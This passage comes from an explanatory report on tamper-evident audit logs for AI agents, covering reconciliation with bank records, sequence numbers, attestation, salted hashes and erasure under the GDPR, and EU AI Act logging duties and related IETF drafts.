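| 4,900 euros to Northside Paper, reference h3 | Entry 4 | Nothing, because they match |
| 2,300 euros to another account, no reference | No entry | Who used the key? |
| No payment | Entry 12: payment of 700 euros | Did the bank reject it, or did the request never arrive? |

The auditor should get the statement directly from the bank, since Example Ltd could edit a copy. She also needs a list of every account the agent could use, because one bank's statement doesn't show payments from another bank. Payments near midnight may appear under different dates in the two records, so she should check entries just outside the period before she reports a mismatch.

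An unmatched payment doesn't prove that the agent made it. Whether the agent sent Zhao's fourth email can't be determined because the gateway logged only a shared account, and an employee could likewise have used the leftover bank key. If each agent instance had its own credentials that nobody else could use, the bank could attribute each payment to the instance that made it.

Other actions need other sources, such as a mail server's list of emails or a cloud provider's list of deletions of databases it hosts. If the agent reads a local file, there may be no outside record, so an operator who needs evidence of reads has to set up a second recorder in advance. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every class of consequential action and reconciling the two records routinely instead of waiting for a dispute.

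Kühlewind and Birkholz build this separation into their architecture. The user's software, the agent and each outside service all write their own records, and a service records the request it received at its boundary, not the agent's report. A shared identifier links the records of one task. But the agent passes this identifier on, so a payment outside the logged task may carry a different one or none. An auditor who searched the bank's records only for that identifier would then miss the 2,300 euros. She should search by account and credential first, then use the identifier to match the results.

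Their draft also lets an agent's host act as its recorder. To counter the risk of collusion, it suggests either an independent recorder or registration in a transparency service. Only the independent recorder helps against omissions, because a colluding recorder can leave an action out of what it registers.

### Numbers issued by an outside party

Companies number their cheques in advance so that any missing one has to be explained. An authorization server could number payment grants in the same way. If it issued pay-2207 and pay-2208 to the invoice agent but the log contains only pay-2207, the auditor knows to ask about pay-2208 before seeing a bank statement. There may be a harmless explanation, such as the agent crashing before it could use the grant.

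Sequence numbers reveal a missing action only if the agent must obtain a number before it can act. The custodian in Emirdag's design can assign numbers, but only to records the operator submits, so an action without a record gets no number. A gap in the *aiAuthZ* gateway's numbering would reveal a deleted decision, but not a payment that bypassed the gateway. If the bank had accepted only payments with a numbered grant, the leftover key alone would not have been enough to make one.

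An agent could take a block of 50 numbers before going offline and account for the unused ones when it reconnects. The auditor would then know the maximum number of authorized actions during that period, but not when they happened.

### Registering the first entry

An operator can also leave out an entire log. Suppose a second instance, invoice-agent-0382, made the unapproved payment. Example Ltd could give the auditor the complete log of invoice-agent-0381 and never mention the other instance. Neither log refers to the other, so the auditor would find no broken link.

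To prevent this, each instance could register h0, the hash of its first entry, with a transparency service before it starts work. The auditor would ask the service for every h0 that Example Ltd had registered, and expect a log for each one. The start-up messages that Schneier and Kelsey's recorder sends to a trusted machine serve the same purpose.

The company could start an instance without registering it, so something the agent needs should depend on the registration. For example, an authorization server could require a receipt for h0 before it issued the instance's first token. The server's log of grants would then list every instance the server had authorized, and the auditor could compare that list with the logs she has.

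A registered first entry doesn't show how long the chain became. If Example Ltd handed over only entries 0 to 3, they would still match the registered h0. The auditor also needs later anchors, or a final entry registered when the instance closes.

### Attested hardware

An operator can also omit entries by replacing the recorder with a version that skips certain calls. Remote attestation can expose this replacement. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes a trusted component in the machine, often called a root of trust, that collects and signs measurements of the other components, such as hashes of the software. A verifier compares these measurements with expected values to decide whether the machine is running the approved programs.

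Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE) applies this to AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the security company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and that the Linux Foundation announced in August 2026 that it would govern the specification. A TRACE record links the hardware environment, software, policies, data classification and tools the agent used. TRACE can also use AMD processors that encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud provider's administrators can't read it. The project's page, *TRACE v0.1* (2026), describes the software as a developer preview that may change in incompatible ways before version 1.0.

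*RATS and Behavioral Evidence* (2026), an Internet-Draft from July, explains that successful attestation establishes the software configuration, genuine hardware and the machine's identity, but gives no verifiable record of what the system then did. TRACE adds a record of tools and policies, but the attested software writes that record and may leave things out. OPAQUE's chief executive claims, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, that wide use of TRACE would make it possible to limit what agents may do and to "prove what they actually did", but the second part of that claim goes too far. The unmodified release of SWE-agent dropped tool calls, so attestation would have confirmed that the genuine program was running even though the record had gaps. An auditor therefore has to examine or test the approved program as well as check its hash.

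Attestation also covers only the machine that provides it. Example Ltd could run invoice-agent-0381 on attested hardware with a flawless recorder while another program used the leftover bank key from an ordinary laptop. The company could reduce this risk by creating the bank key inside the attested machine, using software that never releases it, and having the bank accept no other key for that account. Every payment the bank listed would then have come through the approved software. The auditor would still need the bank's list to check that each payment has a log entry, and she would have no assurance about accounts the company hadn't disclosed.

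## How can entries be checked without exposing or keeping private data?

Suppose the owner of Northside Paper works from home, and her invoice contains her name, address and phone number. A year after the payment, she asks Example Ltd to delete these details, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often entitles people to do. If the details are in entry 1, the safeguards against hiding payments also stop the company from granting her request. Removing the details would change h1 and break the chain, and the company couldn't rebuild the chain unnoticed because a transparency service has registered R(0).

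A tool result may also contain a password or a customer's message that an auditor checking one payment has no reason to read.

### Payloads outside the chain

The usual solution is to keep payloads out of the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues put a payload's hash in the entry instead of the payload itself, along with the entry's position, the previous hash and a few readable details (the tool's name, the time and the recorder's identity). The hash chain and the Merkle trees cover only these entries. The recorder encrypts the payloads and stores them elsewhere. An auditor can then confirm that an entry belongs to an anchored batch without reading its payload, and the operator can delete the payload without changing any hash in the chain.

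Entry 4 of the invoice log only partly follows this rule, because it records the payee, the last four digits of the account and user finance-17 in plain text that nobody can remove. Example Ltd could instead write a random identifier for the user and keep a separate list that links identifiers to people. If the employee asked for erasure, the company would delete a line from the list. Using the same identifier in hundreds of entries would still link that person's actions to each other, so a new one for each entry is safer.

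### Why a bare hash may not hide its content

Although a hash function can't be reversed, anyone can hash guesses and compare the results with the hash in the log. A ten-digit account number has ten billion possible values, and a machine that tests a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds. Entry 4 gives the last four digits, which leaves a million possibilities that the same machine can test in a thousandth of a second.

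A longer payload is safer only if its content is unpredictable. If every payment request follows the same template, an attacker has to guess only the payee, account and amount. Equal values also have equal hashes, so a reader can see that two payments went to the same account without knowing which account.

The remedy is to hash each sensitive field together with a secret random value, often called a salt:

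c = H(r ‖ account number)

Here r is 16 random bytes that the recorder generates for this field alone. An attacker also has to guess r, and testing all its possible values at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. To prove the account number later, Example Ltd reveals r and the number, and the auditor recomputes c. The company can't substitute another number, because it would need to find a second pair of values with the same hash.

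The company therefore has to keep r for as long as it may need the proof. Without r, even someone who knows the account number can't show that it matches the entry. Similarly, the supplier can't compare her copy of the invoice with a salted hash in entry 1 unless she has the salt. Example Ltd could send her the salt when it pays, so that she wouldn't depend on the company in a dispute. But then the company could no longer destroy every copy of the salt.

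A keyed hash with one secret key for the whole log needs less storage, but revealing that key to prove one field would expose every other field to guessing.

Bindschaedler and colleagues hash the unencrypted payload, and their description of the scheme includes no salt. Encryption therefore doesn't protect a short, predictable payload, because anyone with the entry can test guesses against the hash. The recorder could prevent this by adding the random value r to the payload before hashing it, then encrypting both. Each entry with predictable content also needs a random value, because an auditor who receives the Merkle proof for entry 4 also gets the hash of entry 5.

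### Three events out of a thousand

An auditor may need to read some payloads. If one key encrypted the whole log, giving it to her would open everything. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead derive a separate key for each event with HKDF, a standard function that computes new keys from an existing one and can't be reversed:

K(t) = HKDF(master secret, number of batch t)

k(t,i) = HKDF(K(t), identifier of event i)

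Suppose the auditor is investigating three events out of a thousand. For each of them, the disclosure works as follows:

1. The operator computes the event's key, k(t,i), and sends it to her with the encrypted payload, the entry and the Merkle proof.
2. She decrypts the payload and hashes the result.
3. She compares this hash with the payload hash in the entry.
4. She uses the Merkle proof to check the entry against the anchored root.

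She can't compute K(t) or the key of any other event from the three keys. The operator has to store only the master secret, because it can derive every other key when needed.

The scheme fails to limit disclosure if a court orders the operator to hand over the batch key K(t), because anyone who has K(t) can derive the keys of all events in the batch. The master secret would open every batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme protects privacy only in a cooperative audit. They suggest zero-knowledge proofs as a future improvement, since these could show that an event complied with a policy without revealing its payload.

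Independent random keys would remove the batch key, but the court could still demand all the event keys or the payloads themselves. In practice, having a separate key for each event lets the operator offer the court the keys to only some events.

### Erasure by destroying keys

An operator can erase an encrypted payload by destroying its only key, which is 32 bytes long. This makes every copy of the payload unreadable, including forgotten backups, so the operator doesn't have to search for them all.

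Keys derived from a master secret are badly suited to erasing single events. Deleting the key for event 4 achieves nothing while the operator has K(0), the key for batch 0, because the operator can recompute the event's key from it. The operator can also recompute K(0) from the master secret. Before destroying both, the operator would have to derive and store the keys of all the other batches and of the other events in batch 0. A simpler design gives each event an independent random key. The keys for 10,000 events take up 320 KB. They need a separate backup, which the operator must purge soon after each deletion.

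The salt has to become unreadable when the operator destroys the key. If the entry contains an unsalted hash of the supplier's account number, anyone can find the number in seconds, even after the operator destroys the key. The operator can store the salt inside the encrypted payload, so that destroying the key makes both unreadable.

An operator can also delete whole batches when it no longer needs them. If Example Ltd deletes entries 0 to 7 and keeps h7 and R(0), an auditor can still check the chain from entry 8 onwards and compute R(1). The deletion removes readable details such as names and times as well as payloads. But nobody can prove anything about entry 4 unless they kept a copy. An auditor also can't tell a routine deletion from one meant to hide something without a record of when and why it happened.

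### Redaction that leaves a record

The gateway in *aiAuthZ* regularly clears the encrypted payloads of rows older than the retention period, marks those rows as redacted, and adds a row to the chain that records the redaction. The chain still verifies because the row hashes cover digests of the content and the gateway's decisions, but not the encrypted payloads.

An auditor can then see when a payload was redacted. If Example Ltd normally kept payloads for a year but redacted the disputed payment two days after the supplier complained, she would want an explanation. Someone with access to the database could clear a payload without logging it, and the chain would still verify. But the row would then have neither a payload nor a redaction record, which would be suspicious.

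*aiAuthZ* calls this method "crypto-erasure", but the method deletes encrypted data rather than destroying a key. One master key protects all the sensitive columns, so the operator can't destroy it to erase only one person's data. Backups made before the redaction still contain the encrypted payload, which the master key can decrypt. The paper mentions no salt in the digests. If they are unsalted, the claim that redacted payloads become unrecoverable is also too strong, because someone could test guesses at a short message such as "pay invoice 1182" against its digest.

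Emirdag's draft removes sensitive values before the operator signs the record and replaces each one with a redaction receipt. The receipt contains the location of the redacted field, the SHA-256 hash of the original value, the policy that required the redaction, and the time. It is part of the record and is unrelated to the receipt a transparency service issues. An authorised person who obtains the original value from elsewhere can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the receipt, so the custodian never needs to hold the value.

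The receipt has no field for a salt (a random value added to data before hashing), and the draft defines the hash as that of the original value. A custodian who received the hash of a ten-digit account number could therefore recover the number in seconds. Adding a secret salt to each original value would prevent this, but the operator would have to keep the salt outside the record.

For payments, credit decisions and access to regulated data, the custodian must reject any record without a redaction receipt. An operator could meet this rule by redacting the account number while leaving the owner's name in a summary, so the rule does not guarantee, as Emirdag argues it does, that signed records of these types never contain raw personal data. The custodian would also have to reject a record with nothing sensitive in it unless the operator redacted something anyway.

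The draft leaves erasure to the custodian but forbids it to delete or modify an admitted record. If redaction misses personal data, the custodian can't satisfy both the draft and an erasure request. It could delete the record's content and keep the header, which holds the values needed to check the chain's links. But the operator's signature also covers the content, so nobody could then verify that signature, although Emirdag says verification doesn't require access to the content. The custodian's own receipt would still confirm the chain hash.

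### What public anchors still reveal

An anchor contains no payload, but it shows that an agent was active. On the blockchain used by Bindschaedler and colleagues, anyone can read the roots, the sender's address, the batch number and the block time. If every batch has the same number of entries and the interval between anchors drops from 100 seconds to 20, the agent is five times as busy. A competitor could learn when a company's agents work, and perhaps notice an incident before the company announces it.

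| Visible detail | What an outsider can infer | Way to reveal less |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address or signing key | Which anchors belong to the same agent | Combine the roots of many agents in one company anchor |
| Time between anchors | How busy the agent is | Anchor on a fixed schedule, even when there are no new entries |
| Range of entries in the statement | Exact number of actions | Replace the range with a salted hash and disclose it to auditors |
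| Agent's name, such as invoice-agent-0381 | What the agent does | Use a random name |

If a transparency service can't identify which agent a batch belongs to, it can't check whether a batch is missing, and an auditor can't get a list of the company's agents from it. A fixed schedule doesn't cause these problems. With a private custodian, the operator can keep the details and restrict who sees them. Emirdag recommends protecting this metadata as strictly as the records' content.

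### Hashes and encrypted remnants under EU law

The GDPR applies to information about an identifiable person. For the supplier's request, it matters whether the GDPR still applies to the hash of a deleted invoice. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed much of this question in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, whose final version it adopted on 7 July 2026.

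| Data on the blockchain | While the secret value exists | After its destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted personal data | Still personal data | Unintelligible, unless the key leaked or someone breaks the encryption |
| Salted or keyed hash | Still personal data | Should no longer be linkable to the original, under similar conditions |
| Unsalted hash | Generally too little protection for a public blockchain | There is no secret value to destroy |
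| "Perfectly hiding" commitment | Reveals nothing about the data by itself | Useless, once the original data is gone too |

A commitment is a value that fixes data without revealing it. A salted SHA-256 hash does the same, but it isn't known to hide data perfectly, so the row on salted hashes is the safer guide for agent logs. The EDPB warns that even the best encryption will eventually fail if a blockchain keeps the data indefinitely.

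In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) advises against putting personal data on a blockchain, even encrypted or hashed. If an organisation needs to, the EDPB prefers a proof of existence, such as a commitment or keyed hash, with the data stored elsewhere. The organisation must also be able to anonymise whatever remains on the chain when someone validly requests erasure, and can't use technical impossibility as an excuse. Anchoring one Merkle root for a batch of salted entries fits this advice better than registering every entry, although the guidelines don't discuss Merkle roots. They do treat public keys and wallet addresses as personal data if these can identify someone, which could apply to the keys of an assistant that works for only one person.

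Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a blockchain that one organisation runs for itself, so much of the guidance may not apply to Example Ltd's local log. The GDPR still applies to any personal data in the log.

A hash's legal status can also depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which are open for consultation, apply this ruling. Example Ltd can link c to the supplier because it has her account number and r. A transparency service that has neither, and no realistic way to get them, might hold only anonymous data. The stricter wording on hashes in the blockchain guidelines is easiest to reconcile with the ruling if it covers organisations that still have the original data.

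However, under the draft, the hashes are personal data for the service too if it processes them on Example Ltd's behalf or is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who can identify the supplier. A legal right to obtain the missing information counts as a realistic means of identification, and a contract that forbids identification is weaker protection than a law against it. A custodian hired by Example Ltd should therefore be more cautious about calling its hashes anonymous than the operator of an independent public log.

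In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data so that it depends on who holds the data. A Council draft of February 2026 removed the change, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The compromise text of 21 May also left it out, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June, when the proposal was still before the Council.

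To grant the supplier's request, Example Ltd would have to destroy the invoice text, the salts and the relevant keys, unless another law, such as the AI Act with its log retention periods, required it to wait. The bank would still know her account number, but without r it couldn't match the number to the hash in the log. If the recorder had used an unsalted hash, the bank could still make that match, and the company would have a much weaker case that the remaining data was anonymous.

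## Do laws and standards require logs of this kind?

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but it doesn't require hash chains, signatures or outside anchors. Its retention rules could delay the supplier's erasure request only if Example Ltd's agent were high-risk, and paying invoices doesn't make a system high-risk.

### Which agents the AI Act covers

The Act doesn't mention AI agents by name, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes. An agent is high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, which include scoring credit applications, filtering CVs and triaging emergency calls. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, and covers AI systems that serve as safety components of products regulated by those laws.

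*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the second route. An AI system that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people.

Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III depends on the purpose its provider intends. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, a system can't be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the uses listed there. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that the draft guidelines treat a system of several agents as a whole, so a provider can't avoid the classification by dividing the work among them. Only a genuinely separable part with a strictly procedural or preparatory task may be excluded. If a bank uses one agent to collect a loan applicant's documents, a second to estimate income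 and a third to recommend a decision, this exception might apply to the first agent but hardly to the second.

Article 6(3) also exempts systems that don't materially influence a decision. Help Net Security doubts that this exemption covers an agent that uses tools and responds to their output without human involvement.

### What the log must make possible

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, which reproduces the legal text, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The system has to be able to record events that help with three tasks:

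- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- monitoring by the provider once the system is on the market
- monitoring by the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses the system

Article 12 lists specific content only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The provider of a credit-scoring agent has to work out which events to log. Refused tool calls, errors and changes of model would be sensible candidates.

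Article 12 contains nothing about hashes, signatures or copies held by outsiders. A local log on an offline machine or an ordinary database table could satisfy it. The article also doesn't require logging capabilities to conform to recognised standards or common specifications, although version 00 of Sharif's draft asserts that Article 12(2) does.

An excellent log can still fail to show compliance with other duties. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Zhao notes that a log of confirmations is evidence of neither. Even an anchor that fixed the exact second a loan officer clicked "approve" would not show what the officer understood.

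### Six months of retention

Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other EU or national law may set a different period. The duty covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 19 sets the same six-month minimum for providers. If a vendor hosts both the agent and its log, the customer may therefore have no logs to keep, and the duty falls mainly on the vendor.

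In both cases, the law leaves the log with a party that may have an interest in changing it, and neither article requires a copy elsewhere. Six months may also be too short for a dispute. If a rejected loan applicant complains after a year, the bank may already have deleted the entries, and an anchored root alone wouldn't show why the bank rejected the loan.

Article 13 also requires providers to explain to deployers how to collect and interpret the logs. For a hash-chained log, useful instructions would cover the canonical form, where the trusted key comes from and what each verification error means.

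### When the duties begin

The Annex III duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, a date that still appears in Help Net Security's article and in version 00 of Sharif's draft. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties, partly because the technical standards were late. It didn't change the text of Articles 12, 19 or 26.

| System | When the logging duties apply |
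|---|---|
| Annex III use, such as credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a product under Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028, subject to any limits the Commission sets |
| Safety component of machinery | Not directly; the Commission may add matching requirements to machinery law |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
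| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The limits in the second row come from a new power that lets the Commission restrict the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. The power covers the logging capability and the provider's duty to keep logs, but not the deployer's duty in Article 26.

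Under Article 111's exemption for older systems, a bank that puts a credit-scoring agent into service in November 2027 falls outside the logging duties until it significantly changes the agent's design. Operators often replace the models behind their agents, and Article 111 doesn't specify whether a new model counts as such a change.

Fines for breaching the duties can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security. The amendment caps fines at the lower of the two figures for "small mid-cap" companies, which have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise.

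### The European and international standards

Article 12 sets goals and leaves the technique to standards bodies, which have nearly finished two relevant documents. *prEN 18229-1*, the first part of a European framework on trustworthy AI, deals with logging. Zhao found it listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September 2026. *ISO/IEC 24970*, on AI system logging, reached stage 50.20 on 28 August. National standards bodies normally begin an eight-week final vote at that stage, so the result could come in late October.

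Zhao could not read either standard, so that survey of current guidance leaves open whether either one requires tamper evidence. The answer will matter most for the European standard. If the Commission recognises it as a harmonised standard under the AI Act, a system that follows it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Following it would still be voluntary. If it required hash chains, a provider without them could try to show compliance another way, but would not have the benefit of the presumption. An international standard gives no such presumption unless the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard.

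In the United States, two drafts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) relate to the evidence that agent operators should keep, but neither is a specification for an agent's log. *NIST AI 300-1*, from July 2026, offers templates for public documentation of datasets and models. It leaves entire systems to future work, so it has no defined field for an approval gate or an execution policy. Zhao proposed in a public comment that the documentation should explain what decides whether an action the model requests takes effect. *NIST AI 200-2*, from August, concerns the evaluation of AI systems.

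The security organisation OWASP comes closer to specifying what log entries should contain. In its list of the ten main risks for agentic applications, it advises operators to log the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. This is industry advice, which companies don't have to follow.

### The standing of the IETF documents

A document with "IETF" on its first page is not necessarily a standard. Much of the cryptography in these logs does come from published RFCs, including the formats for transparency services and their receipts, but those RFCs are general-purpose and none requires anyone to log an agent's actions.

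AIMS is a draft on agent identity and authorization that the IETF's workload identity group has adopted. Version 00, dated September 2026, states that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident", so that people can reconstruct what an agent did and with what authority. It lets each deployment choose its own policy rules and compliance criteria. As Zhao explains, a "MUST" in an Internet-Draft binds only those who want to implement that draft, and creates no legal duty. Adoption means only that the group has agreed to work on the text, and it may still weaken or remove the requirement.

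Most formats designed specifically for agent logs have less standing than AIMS. Sharif's is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit. Its first page gives "Standards Track" as the status its author intends, but the IETF's status page for version 00 showed no publication stream and no area director responsible for guiding it towards approval.

| Document | Standing | Date to note |
|---|---|---|
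| SCITT architecture (RFC 9943) and COSE Receipts (RFC 9942) | Proposed Standards | Published June 2026 |
| JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785) | Informational RFC | Published 2020 |
| AIMS | Working-group draft, version 00 | September 2026 |
| Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | Individual draft, version 01 | Version 00 was due to expire on 29 September 2026 |
| SCITT profile for agents (Emirdag) | Individual draft | Expires 15 October 2026 |
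| AGTP-LOG (Hood) | Individual draft, version 02 | Expires 27 November 2026 |
| AIVS (Stone) | Expired draft | Expired September 2026 |

A draft expires when its author doesn't submit a new version in time, not because reviewers rejected it. An operator that builds on an individual draft should still record the exact version it used. Otherwise an auditor two years later may recompute the hashes under different rules.

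A contract can give any of these documents more force than the IETF does. If Example Ltd promised a customer that its agents would comply with version 00 of AIMS, keeping an editable log could breach the contract, even though no law required a better one.

### Does compliance require a tamper-evident log?

The Help Net Security article argues that ordinary logs are inadequate for high-risk systems. A regulator may ask a company months later to prove that nobody modified its log, and if the company can't, the article claims, the log has no value as evidence. The article concedes that Article 12 doesn't use the word "tamper-proof". Its author is building Asqav, a project that signs agents' log entries. Sharif also presents hash-chained records as a way to meet the AI Act, and works for the company CyberSecAI Ltd. Both have a stake in the argument, which doesn't make it wrong, but a buyer should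 compare such claims with the text of the law.

An editable log still has some value as evidence. An auditor can compare it with the records of a bank or an authorization server, and the log gains credibility where they agree. Financial auditors routinely work with editable accounts.

The same article also claims that any log satisfies the purpose of Article 12 if it chains signed actions and uses a key outside the agent's control. This confuses the protection of a log with its content. Suppose one credit-scoring agent has a signed, anchored chain that contains only tool calls. Another agent writes to an ordinary database, but records model changes and signs that the system may be treating applicants wrongly as well as tool calls. The second log is closer to what Article 12 requires.

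The opposing view is that access controls and write-once storage are enough. Access controls limit who can alter the log, and write-once storage blocks changes and deletions until a set date. The Act's text is compatible with this view. Write-once storage also preserves the entries themselves, which a hash chain can't do.

Regulators also have other ways to deal with a dishonest company. For the systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, the amending regulation allows officials to enter business premises, copy and seal records, and order a company to retain data. Supplying misleading information can lead to a fine. Suppliers and customers have none of these powers. Even an inspector who seals a log can't tell from the log alone whether an administrator rewrote it before it reached write-once storage, but an anchor made before the rewrite would reveal the change.

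As Article 12 is currently written, the case for using ordinary controls to comply with it is therefore stronger. A company that expects to have to convince an outsider still has a good practical reason to anchor its log. Zhao advises buyers who hear of "tamper-proof logs" to ask the vendor which record the agent does not write.

The Commission could still narrow the disagreement in the guidelines the Act requires it to issue on applying Articles 8 to 15 and 26, which include the logging rules. No authority or court has tested either view through enforcement, because the high-risk duties, including Article 12, don't apply before December 2027. Until then, a judge weighing an agent's log in a contract dispute will apply the ordinary rules of evidence.
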